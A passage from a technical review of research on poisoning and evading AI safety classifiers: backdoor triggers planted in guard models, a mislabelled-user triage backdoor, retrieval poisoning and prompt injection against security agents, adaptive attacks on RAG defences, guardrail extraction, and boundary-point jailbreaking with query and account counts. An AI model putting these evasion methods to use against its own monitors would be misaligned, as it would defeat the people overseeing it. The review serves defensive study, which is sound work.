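The team repeated the experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 and an internal Anthropic dataset, adding equal numbers of poisoned examples and correctly labelled variants of the trigger. With 32 poisoned examples, the classifier passed 67 of 100 harmful items that contained the trigger, and with 128 it passed all 100. Neither poisoned classifier did much worse than the clean one on stored sets of jailbreaks. Each result comes from a single training run, so the 67 could have been quite different in another run.

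Bowers and colleagues used fixed sets of attacks, and they acknowledge that human testers who adapt their attacks might have found a weakness. Their trigger also gave the classifier a plausible reason not to flag the query. A meaningless string used as the trigger might need more or fewer examples and have different side effects.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built backdoored safe/unsafe classifiers from six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, usually with 10% of the training data poisoned. In the strongest version for each model, the false negative rate without the trigger was between 0% and 14%. With the trigger, it was between 70% and 100% for five models, but only 15% for Llama 3.1 8B.

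A high success rate does not prove that the classifier learned the intended trigger. Hughes and colleagues also replaced the trigger with thousands of random vocabulary items. In a classifier based on Qwen3 4B, 97% of these changed the verdict too. Adding almost anything to a harmful prompt apparently made that classifier pass it. This is a serious fault, but a tester could discover it by accident.

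### Why clean data does not dilute a rare trigger

A logistic regression classifier shows why the count can matter more than the share. Give the trigger its own feature x, which is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, with a weight w that starts at zero. After each training example, the learning algorithm changes the weight by

change in w = η(y − p)x

Here η is the learning rate, y is 1 for a harmful label and 0 for a harmless one, and p is the classifier's current probability of harm. In a clean example without the trigger, x is 0, so w does not change, however many such examples the classifier trains on.

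Suppose the other features of a harmful item add up to 4, which corresponds to a 98% probability of harm, and the learning rate is 0.1. The first poisoned example lowers w by almost 0.1. After about 50 poisoned examples, w reaches −4 and cancels the evidence of harm. The poisoned examples also lower the weights of the other features, but clean harmful examples raise them again. Halving the learning rate doubles the number of poisoned examples needed to about 100. Souly and colleagues also found that a lower learning rate increased the number needed, but the effect was weaker.

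*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives a similar explanation for language models. A trigger almost never occurs in natural data, so the easiest way for a model to fit the poisoned examples is to learn a shortcut from the trigger to the planted answer that ignores the rest of the input. But language models use the same parameters for many inputs, so training on clean text can disturb the shortcut even when the text doesn't contain the trigger. This may be why backdoors fade during clean training.

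Proportions still matter, specifically the poisoned share of the examples that contain the trigger. If 32 of 33,000 examples are poisoned and no clean example contains the trigger, the poisoned share is 0.1% overall but 100% among examples with the trigger. Adding more clean data without the trigger does not lower the second figure. If the trigger is instead a word that appears in 1% of genuine examples, a training set of 100,000 has 1,000 clean examples with the word, and 32 poisoned ones make up only 3% of the examples that contain it. Doubling the clean data roughly halves that share.

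Kearns and Li's limit on malicious noise is a proportion of the training examples because it concerns errors on ordinary items, where genuine examples counteract planted ones.

The constant count does not hold in every setting. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work by Rando and Tramèr on training from human preferences, in which poisoning less than about 5% of the data failed to create a universal backdoor. Clarke and colleagues also found that clean data can strengthen a backdoor. They trained a small image classifier on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the label 7, together with correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network then classified 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s. When they added 9,000 clean pictures of the digits 0 to 4 to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%.

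Without the clean pictures, either the patch or the shape of the digits could have accounted for the label 7. The clean pictures showed the same shapes with other labels, which left the patch as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a regression model in which the strength of the backdoor is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n<sub>p</sub> + c/(a + q·n<sub>c</sub>))

In the formula, n<sub>p</sub> and n<sub>c</sub> are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c set how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, L rises from 3% without clean data to 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. In an experiment of the same size on Qwen3 8B, the planted behaviour rose from 0% to 72%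 of responses to prompts with the trigger. The researchers chose the constants to illustrate the pattern, so the close match is not an independent test of the formula.

An operator who trains a trial model on a contractor's batch alone could therefore find nothing wrong, and still get a backdoor after training on the batch mixed with the company's own examples. Clarke and colleagues have shown this only with an image classifier and two small language models, on data they constructed.

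### Alert triage and the constant answer

Karlsen and Eilertsen applied poisoning to alert triage by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B on short synthetic alerts, each with a user's name and a line about a suspicious process. The clean dataset had 850 benign and 150 malicious alerts. The poisoned version also had 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice, mislabelled "benign". They held back a tenth of each dataset for validation and tested every model on another 100 malicious alerts from Alice.

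| Model | Llama: accuracy | Llama: Alice's alerts passed | Qwen: accuracy | Qwen: Alice's alerts passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not fine-tuned | 18.0% | 0% | 17.3% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on clean data | 96% | 20% | 86% | 71% |
| Fine-tuned on poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% | 82.7% | 100% |

They conclude that the poisoned models are far more accurate than the untuned ones and have a hidden blind spot for Alice. But the scores also fit a model that calls every alert benign.

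The sizes of the validation sets make this possible to check. The clean set contains 100 alerts, so every score on it must be a whole percentage. The mixed set contains 110 alerts, of which 82.7% is 91. The untuned Qwen model's 17.3% is 19 out of 110, and the two counts add up to 110. The paper reports the 17.3% as a score on the clean set, but it fits only the mixed one.

If 91 alerts in the mixed set are labelled "benign" and 19 "malicious", a model that always answers "benign" scores 82.7%, and one that always answers "malicious" scores 17.3%. A random tenth of the data would contain 15 malicious labels on average, so 19 is well within normal variation. The results for Alice are also consistent with models that always give the same answer, since the untuned models passed none of her alerts and the poisoned ones passed all of them. The poisoned Llama and Qwen models also have identical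 scores, which would be surprising if they were making mistakes independently.

Accuracy can't settle the matter, because very different classifiers can have the same score:

| Hypothetical poisoned model | Malicious alerts flagged, of 19 | Benign-labelled alerts passed, of 91 | Alice's alerts passed | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blind only to Alice | 19 | 91 | all | 100% |
| Blind only to Alice, with many false alarms | 19 | 72 | all | 82.7% |
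| Always answers "benign" | 0 | 91 | all | 82.7% |

The problem gets worse as harmful items become rarer, because a classifier that passes everything then scores even higher.

The untuned Llama model's 18.0% suggests that the clean set contains 18 malicious alerts, in which case always answering "benign" would score 82%. The clean Qwen model did only four points better than that. If it missed 71% of everyone's malicious alerts, as it did with Alice's, and raised no false alarms, it would score about 87%. The same calculation for the clean Llama model, with 20% missed, gives 96%. Both results are within about a point of the reported scores. Karlsen and Eilertsen attribute Qwen's 71% to difficulty with Alice's alerts, but the model may have been poor at recognising malicious alerts from anyone.

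The paper does not report the poisoned models' false negative rate on other users' malicious alerts or their false positive rate on benign ones. If both are low, the backdoor is real and specific. If the false negative rate is near 100%, the models learned to give the same answer for every alert. The difference matters because a triage model that never escalates anything would soon attract attention, while one that ignores a single user could go unnoticed for months. Without these figures, the experiment does not establish a targeted backdoor in alert triage, though the results of Bowers and colleagues make one plausible.

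### Provenance checks, filters and rewriting

If the number of planted examples matters more than their share of the training data, a defence has to remove nearly all of them. If 32 are enough for the attack to work and a filter catches 90%, the attacker only has to plant about 320.

Provenance checks record where each example came from and who changed it. Hu and colleagues recommend controlling the sources of pretraining data. Bowers and colleagues recommend restricting access to a classifier's training set, and also mention automated review of every example and every change to the data. Neither team tested these measures. Provenance checks would help most against outsiders and least against an insider who is allowed to edit the data. For a downloaded model, a matching hash shows only that the publisher's file arrived unchanged.

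Ordinary quality filters are a weak defence against poisoning. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with their natural comments, so the filters hardly distinguished between the two. Rewriting the text with a language model, which some developers do to improve their data, removed the more artificial kinds of poison but preserved about two thirds of planted false claims.

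Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, tested a defence in which a language model rewrites every training example before fine-tuning, guided by similar harmless examples in its prompt. Across five types of backdoor and four chat models, this cut the average attack success rate from 74.6% to 30.7%. Rewriting without the harmless examples reduced it to 40.2%. CleanGen, a defence that filters suspicious tokens while the chat model answers, reduced it to 49.0%, and lower numerical precision reduced it only to 71.5%. In a timing test on one model, rewriting increased total training and testing time from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes, while CleanGen increased it to 33.7 minutes.

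The attack still works almost a third of the time, which is a poor result for a security system. The rewriting method also may not transfer to classifiers. In a chat model's training data, the harmful answer is the poison, so making it harmless removes the problem. But a guard model needs harmful examples to learn what to flag. If the rewriter makes those examples harmless but leaves their "unsafe" labels in place, it creates new errors. Halloran and Bhatt did not test this case.

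### Searching a finished model for triggers

An operator who downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data, and so can only search the model itself. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026) relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. With suitable prompts, they often reproduce an example, including the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents this research as groundwork for a practical scanner.

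*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a later experiment that found little memorised material. Only one of 512 texts sampled from a backdoored model was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. However, the trigger was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. According to Hughes and colleagues, the memorisation method assumes that the trigger is a single fixed phrase, so the experiment is weak evidence about how well the method finds such triggers.

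Hughes and colleagues tested methods for finding triggers on a collection of about 800 backdoored models. Their most successful method adds each candidate string to about 150 prompts and ranks the candidates by how often they produce the bad behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that construct a trigger step by step never found the real one and produced general jailbreaks instead.

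The ranking method had a large advantage because the researchers had put the real trigger in the pool with about 24,000 random tokens. An operator could replace the pool with a model's whole vocabulary, which would cover single-token triggers. But 24,000 tokens form 576 million ordered pairs, so the same search becomes impractical for phrases. A high rank can also mislead. The real trigger ranked first in the Qwen3 4B classifier that passed harmful prompts when almost anything was added to them, but most other candidates worked too.

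Operators of guard models have one advantage in such a search because they know the behaviour to look for, a harmful item labelled "safe". But that isn't always enough. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work back from a known bad action to triggers defined by their meaning, such as a statement that it is a certain year. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for a backdoor's trigger without running the model. The method computes a statistic from the fine-tuned weights and uses it to rank every token in the vocabulary. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. However, both models used have fewer than 400 million parameters, and Khilar also found two ways to defeat the method. In eight training runs with an added penalty, the trigger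 still ranked first in some part of the weights, but not overall.

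## Experiments that change what a model reads before it judges

An attacker who cannot tamper with a model's training data may still be able to tamper with the documents it reads. Searching the model for backdoor triggers would not reveal a false document among them.

### How a passage reaches the model

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up documents and gives them to a language model along with the question. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into three stages. First, software splits the documents into passages and converts each into an embedding. When a question arrives, the system converts it too, finds the passages with the closest embeddings, and has a second model reorder them. Finally, it copies the best few into the prompt, and the model answers from those passages and its training. A triage system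 could use RAG to look up past incidents that resemble a new alert.

A planted passage has no effect unless the search returns it and the model then relies on it. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, treat these as two separate probabilities, which multiply:

chance of success = chance that the search returns the passage × chance that the model follows it once returned

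If the search returns the planted passage for 20% of the relevant questions and the model follows it half the time, the attack succeeds for 10% of them. Many experiments put the passage straight into the prompt, as if the search always returned it, so they measure only how often the model follows it.

### Harmless passages also change verdicts

A researcher needs to know how often a harmless passage would change a verdict before blaming a planted passage for the change. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured this for three versions of Llama Guard and two general-purpose OpenAI models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, which the researchers prompted to act as guards. For each of 6,795 harmful requests, they retrieved the five best-matching passages from English Wikipedia. Each guard judged the request twice, once alone and once with the passages in the same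 message.

On average, 10.9% of the verdicts changed. The rate ranged from 3% to 24% across the five guards. Llama Guard 4 had the highest rate, and the other four averaged about 7.6%. Of the changes, 72% turned a correct "unsafe" into "safe", and the false negative rate rose by 7.3 percentage points.

The guards also judged about 54,000 answers that eight language models had given to these requests. Adding the passages changed 8.4% of these verdicts. The answers did not come with correct labels, so the researchers checked 150 of the changes by hand and found that 64% had gone from right to wrong. Some of these errors were harmless answers marked "unsafe". In a larger sample of 200 changes, which included answers to harmless requests, 46.5% went from "safe" to "unsafe".

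The passages were harmless in that they came from Wikipedia and no attacker had planted them. But a passage that matches a harmful request may discuss the same dangerous subject, and a guard might react to that. She and colleagues therefore repeated the test with five random Wikipedia passages per request. Verdicts still changed, less often than before for three guards and more often for the other two, so the subject of the passages was not the main cause. The number of passages was not the main cause either, since one passage per request was enough to cause most of the changes.

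The researchers also tested 1,569 harmless requests, chosen because guards tend to flag them by mistake. About 14% of these verdicts changed, and two thirds of the changes corrected a false alarm. With both kinds of request, roughly seven in ten changes were towards "safe" and three in ten went the other way. An operator could not fully repair the problem by adjusting the threshold, because that would move every changed verdict in the same direction.

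Other general remedies also had little effect. Having GPT-oss-120B reason for longer reduced the share of changed verdicts by about 0.5 percentage points for requests and 1.5 for answers. Telling the guards to ignore the passages made changes rarer in three of the five when they judged requests, but in four of the five a larger share of the remaining changes were for the worse. An operator could instead show the guard only the user's request, but the guard would then miss any instructions hidden in the passages, and a triage agent needs the passages to do its job.

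A poisoning study without this kind of control can greatly overstate the effect of false content. If a poisoned document changes 12% of a guard's verdicts and a harmless one changes 11%, the false content may account for very little of the effect.

### Unfamiliar subjects and new policies

In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave irrelevant background information to 13 models that judge safety, and the models' F1 scores hardly fell. This seems to be the opposite result, but F1 can stay level while verdicts change in both directions, which is why She and colleagues counted the changed verdicts. The background information, usually an explanation of a term or event, was also much shorter than the Wikipedia passages, which each had at least 1,000 characters.

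Relevant explanations raised the average F1 by 0.06 on 194 prompts containing slang or events from after July 2024. The models changed their verdicts about twice as often on these prompts as on a multilingual set with more familiar content, and more often when a prompt contained rarer words. These changes are useful when the explanation is correct, but the pattern suggests that a false document will have the most influence on subjects that the model's training data covers least.

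Alloula and colleagues also changed the safety policy in the prompt. One version declared any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. On the multilingual set, the new policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the models changed only about 5%. The models followed the policies more than twice as well when the researchers kept the definitions but asked for category "1" or "2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe". These results suggest that writing a new policy into the prompt, the obvious repair for concept drift, may leave most of the outdated verdicts in place.

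### Mislabelled records in an intrusion detector

Most studies of retrieval poisoning use factual questions, but Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, poisoned a system that gives security verdicts. Its library holds 2,000 labelled records of network traffic, 200 for each of nine attack classes and one harmless class. For each new connection, the system retrieves the five best-matching records, and the language model Mistral-7B names the class.

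The researchers added attack records labelled "benign" to the library. The F1 score, averaged over the ten classes, was 0.270 with a clean library. It fell to 0.265 when the planted records equalled 1% of the library, and to 0.167 at 30%. Even the clean score is poor compared with the 0.678 that a decision-tree method scored on the same connections. A competent detector might respond quite differently to poisoning.

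Adding one or two false records did not change the score. Apurba and colleagues think the clean records retrieved alongside the false ones outweighed them. But the test could hardly have detected an effect. The system retrieved five records for each of 499 test connections, or 2,495 in total, from a library of about 2,000, so it retrieved each record an average of 1.25 times. One planted record would probably have affected only one or two verdicts, though that might be all an attacker needs.

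The clean records did help against prompt injection. When one of the five retrieved records contained an instruction to the model, the attack succeeded in 0.6% to 2.4% of cases, depending on the wording. When the system retrieved only that record, the attack succeeded in 35% to 55% of cases.

### One false write-up among thousands

*Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) tested how a single false write-up affects an agent that looks for ways to break into software. The agent could search a library of 8,651 security write-ups. Its targets were 11 capture-the-flag challenges (exercises with deliberately vulnerable programs) and 11 real vulnerabilities. The researchers mainly used Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, and repeated some tests with GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Newer models have since replaced all four.

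The researchers counted a write-up as adopted if the agent's strategy depended on a claim that appeared only there. This is a better measure than the number of changed answers, because a harmless document could not have supplied the claim. In some tests they gave the agent the write-up, and in others the agent had to find it. When an attack failed in the tests that required searching, the agent had often found the write-up and rejected it.

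Park and colleagues explain the results with what they call the Verification Boundary. It has three levels, based on the evidence the agent could use to reject a false claim:

| Level | Possible evidence against the claim | Example | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code-verifiable | Files the agent can read | A claim about the database program SQLite that the challenge's code contradicted | Rejected |
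| Knowledge-verifiable | What the model learned in training | A claim about a memory safeguard in Redis, another database program | An earlier model adopted it, but Opus 4.6 rejected it |
| Runtime-dependent | The behaviour of software the agent has not examined | A claim about how a system library reads an unusual form of network address | Claude, GPT-5.3 and Gemini all adopted it |

Opus 4.6 rejected the Redis claim by citing how Redis isolates the scripts it runs. It also rejected false claims in some of the challenges that had misled Opus 4. Better training can therefore move a claim from the third level to the second, but it can't give a model knowledge of software behaviour that nobody had documented when the training data were collected.

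New vulnerabilities are the hardest case. Opus 4.6 rejected false write-ups about three well-known older vulnerabilities, including Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a widely used logging program. But it adopted the false claims about seven of the eight vulnerabilities that became public after its training data ended, all except Redis. An operator most needs the model to look things up in the first days after a disclosure, when the model's training data doesn't cover the vulnerability and few other write-ups exist to contradict a false one.

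The levels are less firmly established than they appear in the table. Park and colleagues assigned them partly by which claims the models adopted, so the finding that models adopt runtime-dependent claims is partly true by definition. A stronger test would assign each claim a level before running the models. The SQLite challenge also appears among the runtime-dependent cases in another test, where all three model families adopted the false claim. The paper does not explain why the results differ, though the agent that rejected the claim had tools and may have examined more of the code.

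The samples are also small. A model that adopted such claims only 65% of the time would still adopt all seven about 5% of the time. A model that adopted false claims about older vulnerabilities 63% of the time would reject all three about 5% of the time.

In some tests, the researchers removed correct write-ups that would have competed with the false one. This imitates the first hours after a disclosure, but it does not show how often a real search would return only the false document. The recorded cases of planted content outside the laboratory don't show that either.

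Finally, the agents were solving challenges, not triaging alerts. The paper lists outcomes for nine challenges. In four, the false write-up led the agent to dismiss a real vulnerability, which resembles wrongly closing an alert. In the other five, the agent pursued a useless or flawed attack method, which has no clear equivalent in triage.

### What each defence needs

The simplest defence is to have the model check claims against evidence it already has. Park and colleagues told the agent to separate claims it could verify from those it could not. In five challenges with runtime-dependent claims, the agent's adoption of those claims fell from 100% to roughly zero. The agent only had to avoid building a strategy on a claim it could not verify, not disprove it, and it could still work from the challenge's source code. With a new vulnerability and no other evidence, the same instruction could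 leave the agent without an answer, and the researchers recommend referring such cases to a person.

Instructions work less well when the retrieved documents are the only evidence. In *Cordon-MAS*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to look for contradictions between documents and ignore suspicious information. This reduced the attack's success rate from 34% to 24%. In many of the attacks that still succeeded, the model identified a contradiction while reasoning but still endorsed the false claim.

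Other defences compare several sources. RobustRAG, for example, gets separate answers from separate groups of retrieved passages and combines them. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) points out that this takes extra calls to the model and assumes that clean passages outnumber planted ones. *RAGSentinel* (2026), which removes passages that do not fit the consensus, makes the same assumption. If an attacker supplies most of the passages, comparing them favours the false claim.

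Filters are meant to remove planted passages before the model uses them, but a filter may recognise only one kind of attack. In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026), a small model caught 99.4% of malicious passages in the paper's own test set and wrongly flagged 2.6% of harmless ones. It caught almost none of the passages from PoisonedRAG, a well-known attack that plants fluent false statements. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that relies on a statistical peculiarity of PoisonedRAG texts, so it may miss other false documents.

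Choudhary and colleagues filter passages by how strongly they influence the answer, which is a more general signal. A few planted passages can override many clean ones only if their influence is unusually strong. The filter estimates each passage's influence from the model's attention weights, which indicate how much the model draws on each part of its input, and removes passages that stand out. This requires most passages to be clean and at least two clean passages to support the right answer. If only one honest document covers a new vulnerability, the filter may remove it for standing out.

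The last approach restricts what retrieved text can influence. In Cordon-MAS, the system of Yu and colleagues, only one component reads the documents, and it reduces them to short factual claims. A second component gives each claim a risk score:

risk = influence on the answer × (1 − support from other sources)

The system rejects claims that score above 0.65. A third component decides whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question, and a fourth writes the answer without seeing the documents. Hidden instructions therefore cannot directly reach the fourth component, but a false claim can if it passes the checks. A claim with an influence of 0.9 and no support scores 0.9 and fails. If half of the comparable claims from other documents agree with it, it scores 0.45 and passes, whether or not those documents are trustworthy.

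Even with no attack under way, Cordon-MAS declined to answer 40% of questions. If a triage system did the same with the 194 daily alerts in the earlier example, about 78 a day would go to an analyst. When Cordon-MAS did answer, it was right more often than an undefended system, but it answered slightly fewer of all the questions correctly, about 49% compared with 53%.

A defence can also make results worse without the usual measure showing it. Apurba and colleagues report that when planted records equalled 30% of the library, their defence, which moves suspicious records down the ranking, kept 57% of the clean F1 score, while the undefended system kept 62%. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, recommend comparing each question under four conditions, with and without poisoning and with and without the defence. On two sets of factual questions, they found that defences prevented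 some attacks but also introduced answers containing the attacker's target. The defences ranked differently depending on what counted as a successful attack.

### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these results come from attacks that were not designed to evade the defence. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) cites earlier machine learning research that shows why this is a weak test. Ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs all failed once attackers designed their inputs to evade them. Researchers later defeated seven of nine defences accepted at a single conference in the same way, and then another 13.

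Attacks on retrieval defences show the same pattern where researchers have tried them:

| Defence | Success with no defence | Success against the defence | Success of attacks designed for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction to look for contradictions | 34% | 24% | Not reported |
| RobustRAG | 27.5% | 14.3% | Not reported |
| Attention filter | 24% | 7–9% | Up to 35% |
| Cordon-MAS | 27.5% | 2.1% | Planted claims passed all checks in up to 63.3% of attempts |

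The rows use different questions and attacks, so the table is not a ranking of the defences. The figures for the attention filter are averages over five models and two attacks on one set of multiple-choice questions. Choudhary and colleagues report a lower average of 6.6%, but this matches their detailed results only if one picks the best of three filter settings separately for each case. An operator has to choose one setting in advance, which gives an average between 7.3% and 8.8%.

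Their adaptive attack needed full access to the model and the other retrieved passages, and up to 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours) of computation per question. Few attackers could meet those conditions today. The computation required limited the researchers to 20 questions per dataset, so the 35% success rate represents seven successes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 59%.

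Defeating Cordon-MAS took less technical effort. The most successful attack planted several documents that supported one another, and the system counted them as independent confirmation. The 2.1% figure for ordinary attacks is uncertain, because on one dataset of scientific claims their success rate was 2.0% in one random sample of questions and 26.5% in another.

An adaptive attack can fail for reasons other than a strong defence. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested three attacks, each designed to evade one layer of a defence, and none did better than the ordinary attack. But one of the three could not produce a planted text for 40 of the 72 test items, so it could not succeed on those.

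Park and colleagues did not test adaptive attackers, but they expect some to publish several consistent false write-ups or to imitate a vendor's official notices. Comparing the texts would not expose either tactic. Yu and colleagues conclude that a system then needs information from outside the collection, such as a verified record of who published each document.

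## Experiments on probing, and on noticing it

An attacker who cannot write to a model's training data or the documents it reads can still send it items and watch what happens to them. The experiments test how much an attacker can learn from the answers and whether the operator could have noticed the probing.

### What an attacker wants from the answers

Some attackers only want to get one item past a classifier, such as a phishing email. Others look for a pattern that gets many items past it, such as text that stops a guard model from flagging any request it accompanies. Still others want a surrogate model that they can search for errors in private.

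| Aim | Answers it needs | What makes it easier | Trace it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass one item | One "allowed", after any number of refusals | A score or a stated reason | Perhaps only a few refusals |
| Find a pattern that passes many items | Labels for many similar items | A score | Many similar queries and many flags |
| Build a surrogate | Labels for a wide range of items | Scores and reasons, which add information to each label | Many varied queries |

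Response time can also leak information. If a system sends suspicious items to a slower classifier, a delayed "allowed" may reveal that the first classifier flagged the item.

Nearly all the experiments concern chatbots, which reply to the attacker immediately. Someone who sends phishing emails to a company never sees its triage agent's verdict and has to guess it from whether anyone falls for the emails, so the query counts below would be hard to reach against such an agent.

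Two results suggest that probing commercial chatbots is affordable. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* (Yao, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reported surrogates that matched more than 92% of the rules in the guardrails of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3, and cost less than $85 in fees. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an attacker who sees only whether each request was blocked can find patterns that get harmful requests past the classifiers protecting Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

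### What a match of 92% means

Agreement can mislead in the same way as accuracy did in the alert-triage experiment, where a model that called every alert benign would have scored well. Suppose a filter blocks 100 of 1,000 test items and allows the other 900. These three copies all agree with it on 90% of the items:

| Copy | Blocks, of the 100 the filter blocks | Allows, of the 900 the filter allows |
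| --- | --- | --- |
| Always answers "allow" | 0 | 900 |
| Has learned half of the blocks | 50 | 850 |
| Blocks too much | 100 | 800 |

The copy that blocks too much would be the most useful to an attacker, because anything it allows also gets past the original. A researcher therefore has to report agreement separately for blocked and allowed items.

Yao's team got the 92% figure from a multiple-choice test of values covering nine philosophical and ethical dimensions, not from allow-or-block verdicts. Two models trained on similar text might give the same answers without either having copied the other, so the figure means little without the surrogate's score before training.

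Their toxicity scores come closer to measuring what a guardrail does, but the results are mixed. On jailbreak prompts, Llama Guard scored ChatGPT's responses 0.025 and the surrogate's 0.201, where lower is safer. On prompt injections, with GPT-4o as the judge, the surrogate scored 0.470 and ChatGPT 0.528. Neither comparison shows whether the two models refuse the same prompts.

A better test is whether a copy makes the same mistakes as the original. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) reports results for a copy of a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The copy classified 76.4% of the reviews correctly and agreed with the original on 78.3%. If the two models made their errors independently, they could agree on at most 76.4%, however accurate the original was. The excess suggests that the copy had learned some of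 the original's mistakes, but it is small, and the same reviews may be hard for both models to classify.

### Whose refusal it was

A chatbot's refusal may come from its filter or from the model behind it. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured how much each contributes. They put WildGuard, a guard model that reads only text, in front of two open models and sent 100 harmful prompts in each condition. When WildGuard blocks a prompt, the system returns a fixed sentence without calling the model, so the researchers could count the blocks exactly. They used another language model to find refusals among the remaining answers.

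| What the guard read | Blocked by the guard | Refused by the model | Guard's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The last condition cannot occur in a deployed system, because an attacker who disguises a request does not also send the plain version. Some evaluations give the guard the plain version anyway, which makes the guard look far better than it is.

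In the middle condition, attributing every refusal to the filter would be wrong more than half the time. Yao and colleagues queried whole chatbots, so their surrogates imitate some mixture of filter and assistant. Such surrogates may suit an attacker who has to get past both, but they are little evidence of how easily the filter alone can be copied.

Operators can make the same mistake about their own systems. Another of Zhang's tests put the harmful requests in images. When one of the open models was paired with a guard that could read images, the system stopped all 100 requests, and the guard was responsible for 99 of them. With a guard that could read only text, the system stopped 91, all because the model itself refused. If the operator of the second system replaced the model with a more compliant one, the protection would disappear even though the guard hadn't changed.

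### Hiding scores, randomising answers and limiting queries

According to the UK AI Security Institute, most earlier automated attacks need scores or other detailed feedback, so they fail when the attacker learns only whether the system blocked an item. Hiding scores is therefore an easy and useful precaution, as it was for the linear classifiers described earlier, although the Institute's own search succeeded without access to scores.

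Randomising each answer separately is weak protection, because attackers can repeat their queries, as in the halving search described earlier. *ADS-C* (2026) and *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) avoid this weakness by altering a classifier's answers or scores in a way that depends only on the input. The drawback is that an item given a wrong answer gets it every time.

Anthropic has tried a coarser kind of randomness. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the Institute's announcement, reports a preliminary finding that using one of two similarly trained classifiers, chosen at random, may improve robustness, even though each is vulnerable alone. A plausible reason is that a pattern that gets past only one classifier still fails about half the time. The paper gives no figures for this finding, and the Institute did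 not test its search against classifiers whose answers vary a lot.

Limits on queries look more promising, because the search took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers and 800,000 against OpenAI's. With a cap of 1,000 queries a day, one account would need almost two years to send 660,000. If each answer were delayed by five minutes, the default wait of Google's triage agent, one account sending one query at a time would need more than six years for the same number. But 1,000 accounts could finish within a day under the cap, or in a little over two days with the delay, so the effectiveness of both measures depends on how hard it is to open accounts.

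Bans could raise the attacker's costs much further. The Institute notes that its search set off many flags, which would probably have led to bans on ordinary accounts. Its own accounts were exempt, so the experiment does not show that an ordinary customer could have completed the search. The Institute does not say how many queries the classifiers flagged, but if they flagged 30% of the 660,000 and the operator banned each account after ten flags, the attacker would need about 20,000 accounts. At a dollar each, these would cost about 60 times the $330 the Institute spent on queries.

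The same rule would eventually ban most regular customers. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless queries, someone who sends 50 a day collects ten flags in about 20 days. An operator has to look at the rate of flags over some period rather than the running total.

### Why a batch shows what single verdicts do not

Suppose a service has 100,000 accounts, each sending 200 harmless queries a day, and its filter wrongly flags 1% of them. Another account probes the filter with 200 queries close to its boundary, and the filter flags 60. Each of these flags looks like any of the day's 200,000 false ones, but the account's total is unusual. A harmless account gets two flags a day on average, and the chance that it gets ten or more is about 4 in 100,000. An alarm at ten flags would catch the prober and raise about four false alarms a day.

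This assumes that harmless users are all alike. A pharmacist or a security researcher might have 10% of their queries flagged, or about 20 a day. If 500 of the 100,000 accounts belonged to such people, nearly all of them would set off the alarm every day. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take more than 80 hours a day, and automatic bans would drive away customers with good reasons for their questions.

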